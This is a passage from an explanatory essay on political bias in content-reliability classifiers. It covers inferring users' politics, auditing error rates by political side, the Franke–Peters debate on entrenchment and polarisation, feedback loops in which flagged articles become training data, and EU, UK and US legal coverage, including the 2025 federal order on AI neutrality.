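An employer who doesn't know an applicant's politics can't discriminate on that basis, but an algorithm may be able to infer them. Peters cites a study by Kosinski in which a facial recognition algorithm was given pairs of photographs, each showing one liberal and one conservative, and correctly identified which was which in 72% of pairs. Accuracy was 55% for people and 66% for a 100-question personality questionnaire. Other algorithms infer politics from Facebook "likes" that have no obvious political content. A hiring algorithm could therefore mark down applicants who had removed every political clue from their CVs.

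The same ability could help an auditor who has no record of people's politics, but errors in the inferred leanings make a bias look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of reliable posts by left-wing users and 25% of those by right-wing users. The auditor infers each user's side correctly 80% of the time, and both sides post equally often. The measured rates are then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9% for the group labelled left-wing and 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5% = 21% for the group labelled right-wing, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. If the accuracy of the inference is *a*, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 2*a* − 1, provided that mistakes about a user's side are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. An auditor who knows *a* can correct for this.

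### Does classifying people entrench their politics?

People may also change their behaviour once they know that algorithms are classifying them. Franke argues in *Algorithmic Political Bias—an Entrenchment Concern* (2022), a reply to Peters, that this could harden political divisions. Franke builds on the philosopher Ian Hacking's observation that people often grow into the categories others put them in. If software favours applicants from one side, people who want a job or a scholarship have a reason to display that side's politics consistently, and undecided people have a reason to pick a side. Franke thinks this would be bad for democracy because no single position covers everything worth pursuing, so a country benefits when voters switch parties from time to time.

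Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias Can Reduce Political Polarization*, replies to Franke that voting is secret, so someone could display one set of views to an employer and vote for another. Franke therefore has to explain why people's actual views would change, and Peters suggests a reason. In an experiment by Summers and colleagues, people who saw an advertisement for a sophisticated watch brand rated themselves as more sophisticated if they believed an algorithm had chosen it because of their browsing. A reader who keeps getting recommendations for conservative articles might likewise conclude that they are conservative, although the experiment didn't test political labels.

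Peters thinks the opposite reaction may be just as common. Applicants usually don't know which side an employer's software favours, so they are safest with no strong political identity that it could detect. Faking neutrality is difficult, so some people may really become more moderate. Peters leaves open which effect is larger.

The closest evidence for the claim that bias can reduce polarisation is another result from Shafranek's survey. People who read about a manager from their own party rejecting a better-qualified applicant from the other party reported a smaller gap between their feelings towards the two parties than people who had read no story. Reading about discrimination by the other party made no significant difference. However, the respondents were probably embarrassed by their own side rather than worried about being classified, and the survey measured their feelings only once,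 right after the story.

Publishers could react to a text classifier by changing their articles. If they made their politics more obvious, political leaning would become an even easier shortcut for the classifier. If they avoided words that attract flags, the classifier would miss more of what it was trained to catch. Both reactions are plausible, but neither the philosophical exchange nor the survey tested them.

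### Nobody counts the errors by side

Calculating an error rate for each political side requires a leaning for each text, and many unreliable outlets, as noted earlier, don't have one. Baly and colleagues and Kamal and colleagues had the leanings but didn't report these error rates. The gap in published research is well documented, but companies may run such checks privately, so we can only guess how often they skip them.

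The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of personal data that reveal political opinions, which makes it harder to check whether a classifier treats users differently based on their politics. Auditing by media outlet instead avoids most of this difficulty.

A developer who does calculate the rates may still miss the bias if the test labels share the raters' slant, and may choose the more biased of two classifiers. Suppose that 1,000 right-leaning articles are all reliable but the raters marked 100 of them unreliable. A classifier that reproduces the raters' mistakes scores 100% on these articles, and one that correctly marks them all reliable scores 90%, so the developer will choose the first. Better models and more data don't help, since they bring the classifier closer to the same labels.

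### When flags become training data

Once a platform is using a classifier, its decisions can determine what the next version learns. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning articles a month, and 20% are unreliable on each side. Its staff can review 300 of them, and the classifier decides which. The original training data contained 60 unreliable articles from the right and 30 from the left, so the classifier sends two right-leaning articles to review for each left-leaning one. To keep the example simple, it picks at random within each side. Every month, the developer adds the newly confirmed cases and retrains the classifier, which again divides the reviews in proportion to the confirmed cases:

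| | Reviewed, right | Reviewed, left | Found unreliable, right | Found unreliable, left | Total confirmed, right | Total confirmed, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | 60 | 30 |
| Month 1 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Month 2 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 140 | 70 |
| Month 3 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 180 | 90 |

The ratio stays at two to one indefinitely, although the two sides are equally reliable. Every label the reviewers added is correct, so checking their work wouldn't reveal a problem. If the classifier instead sent all 300 articles from whichever side had more confirmed cases, the totals would be 120 to 30 after one month and 180 to 30 after two, so the bias would grow.

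The platform could discover the mistake by dividing the number of unreliable articles it found by the number it reviewed, which gives 20% for both sides. If it treats every unreviewed article as reliable, it will miss the mistake, because the right will appear to have 40 unreliable articles in 1,000 and the left only 20. The best protection is to review some articles at random, whatever the classifier's score. A random sample of 50 articles from each side would include about 10 unreliable ones per side.

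This loop could plausibly make the bias persist, but it has not been documented. To show that it has happened, researchers would need a platform's records of which articles it reviewed and which it used for retraining, and outsiders rarely see those records.

### What the law covers

Legal protection is less consistent for political opinion than for race or sex. When Peters compared the rules in 2022, Germany and the EU protected political belief, while the United Kingdom and many American states didn't treat it as a protected characteristic. The British government's guidance stated that dismissing someone for their political beliefs was not automatically unfair. Even where protection is strong, the law may permit discrimination against extremist views, and people disagree about which views are extremist.

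Rules against political discrimination mainly concern how employers treat people. A ban on political discrimination at work wouldn't help a publisher whose accurate articles a platform keeps flagging, because the publisher isn't the platform's employee.

A US executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Guidance issued by the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 directs agencies to include these principles in contracts and to ask vendors for documentation.

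The order defines a large language model as a generative model that answers prompts in natural language. This definition includes a language model that an agency buys and prompts to sort articles, but not a BERT classifier that can only output "reliable" or "unreliable". Neither document governs how a private platform moderates its users.

Even for the models it covers, the neutrality principle targets developers who intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output. A classifier can wrongly flag more articles from one side without anyone intending it. The truth-seeking principle, which calls for accuracy and objectivity, comes closer to covering such errors, but the order sets no limit on the difference in error rates between left-leaning and right-leaning articles.

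The order weakens Peters's first and fourth steps for companies that sell language models to the government, because they now have a financial reason to look for political bias, which few had in 2022. It changes much less for a small team training a reliability classifier for a news aggregator, and it doesn't necessarily change what annotators think is acceptable.

The order may also direct attention to errors against one side. Its main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left. A vendor that wants to satisfy the current administration has more reason to look for errors against conservatives than against liberals, and could fix the former without measuring the latter.
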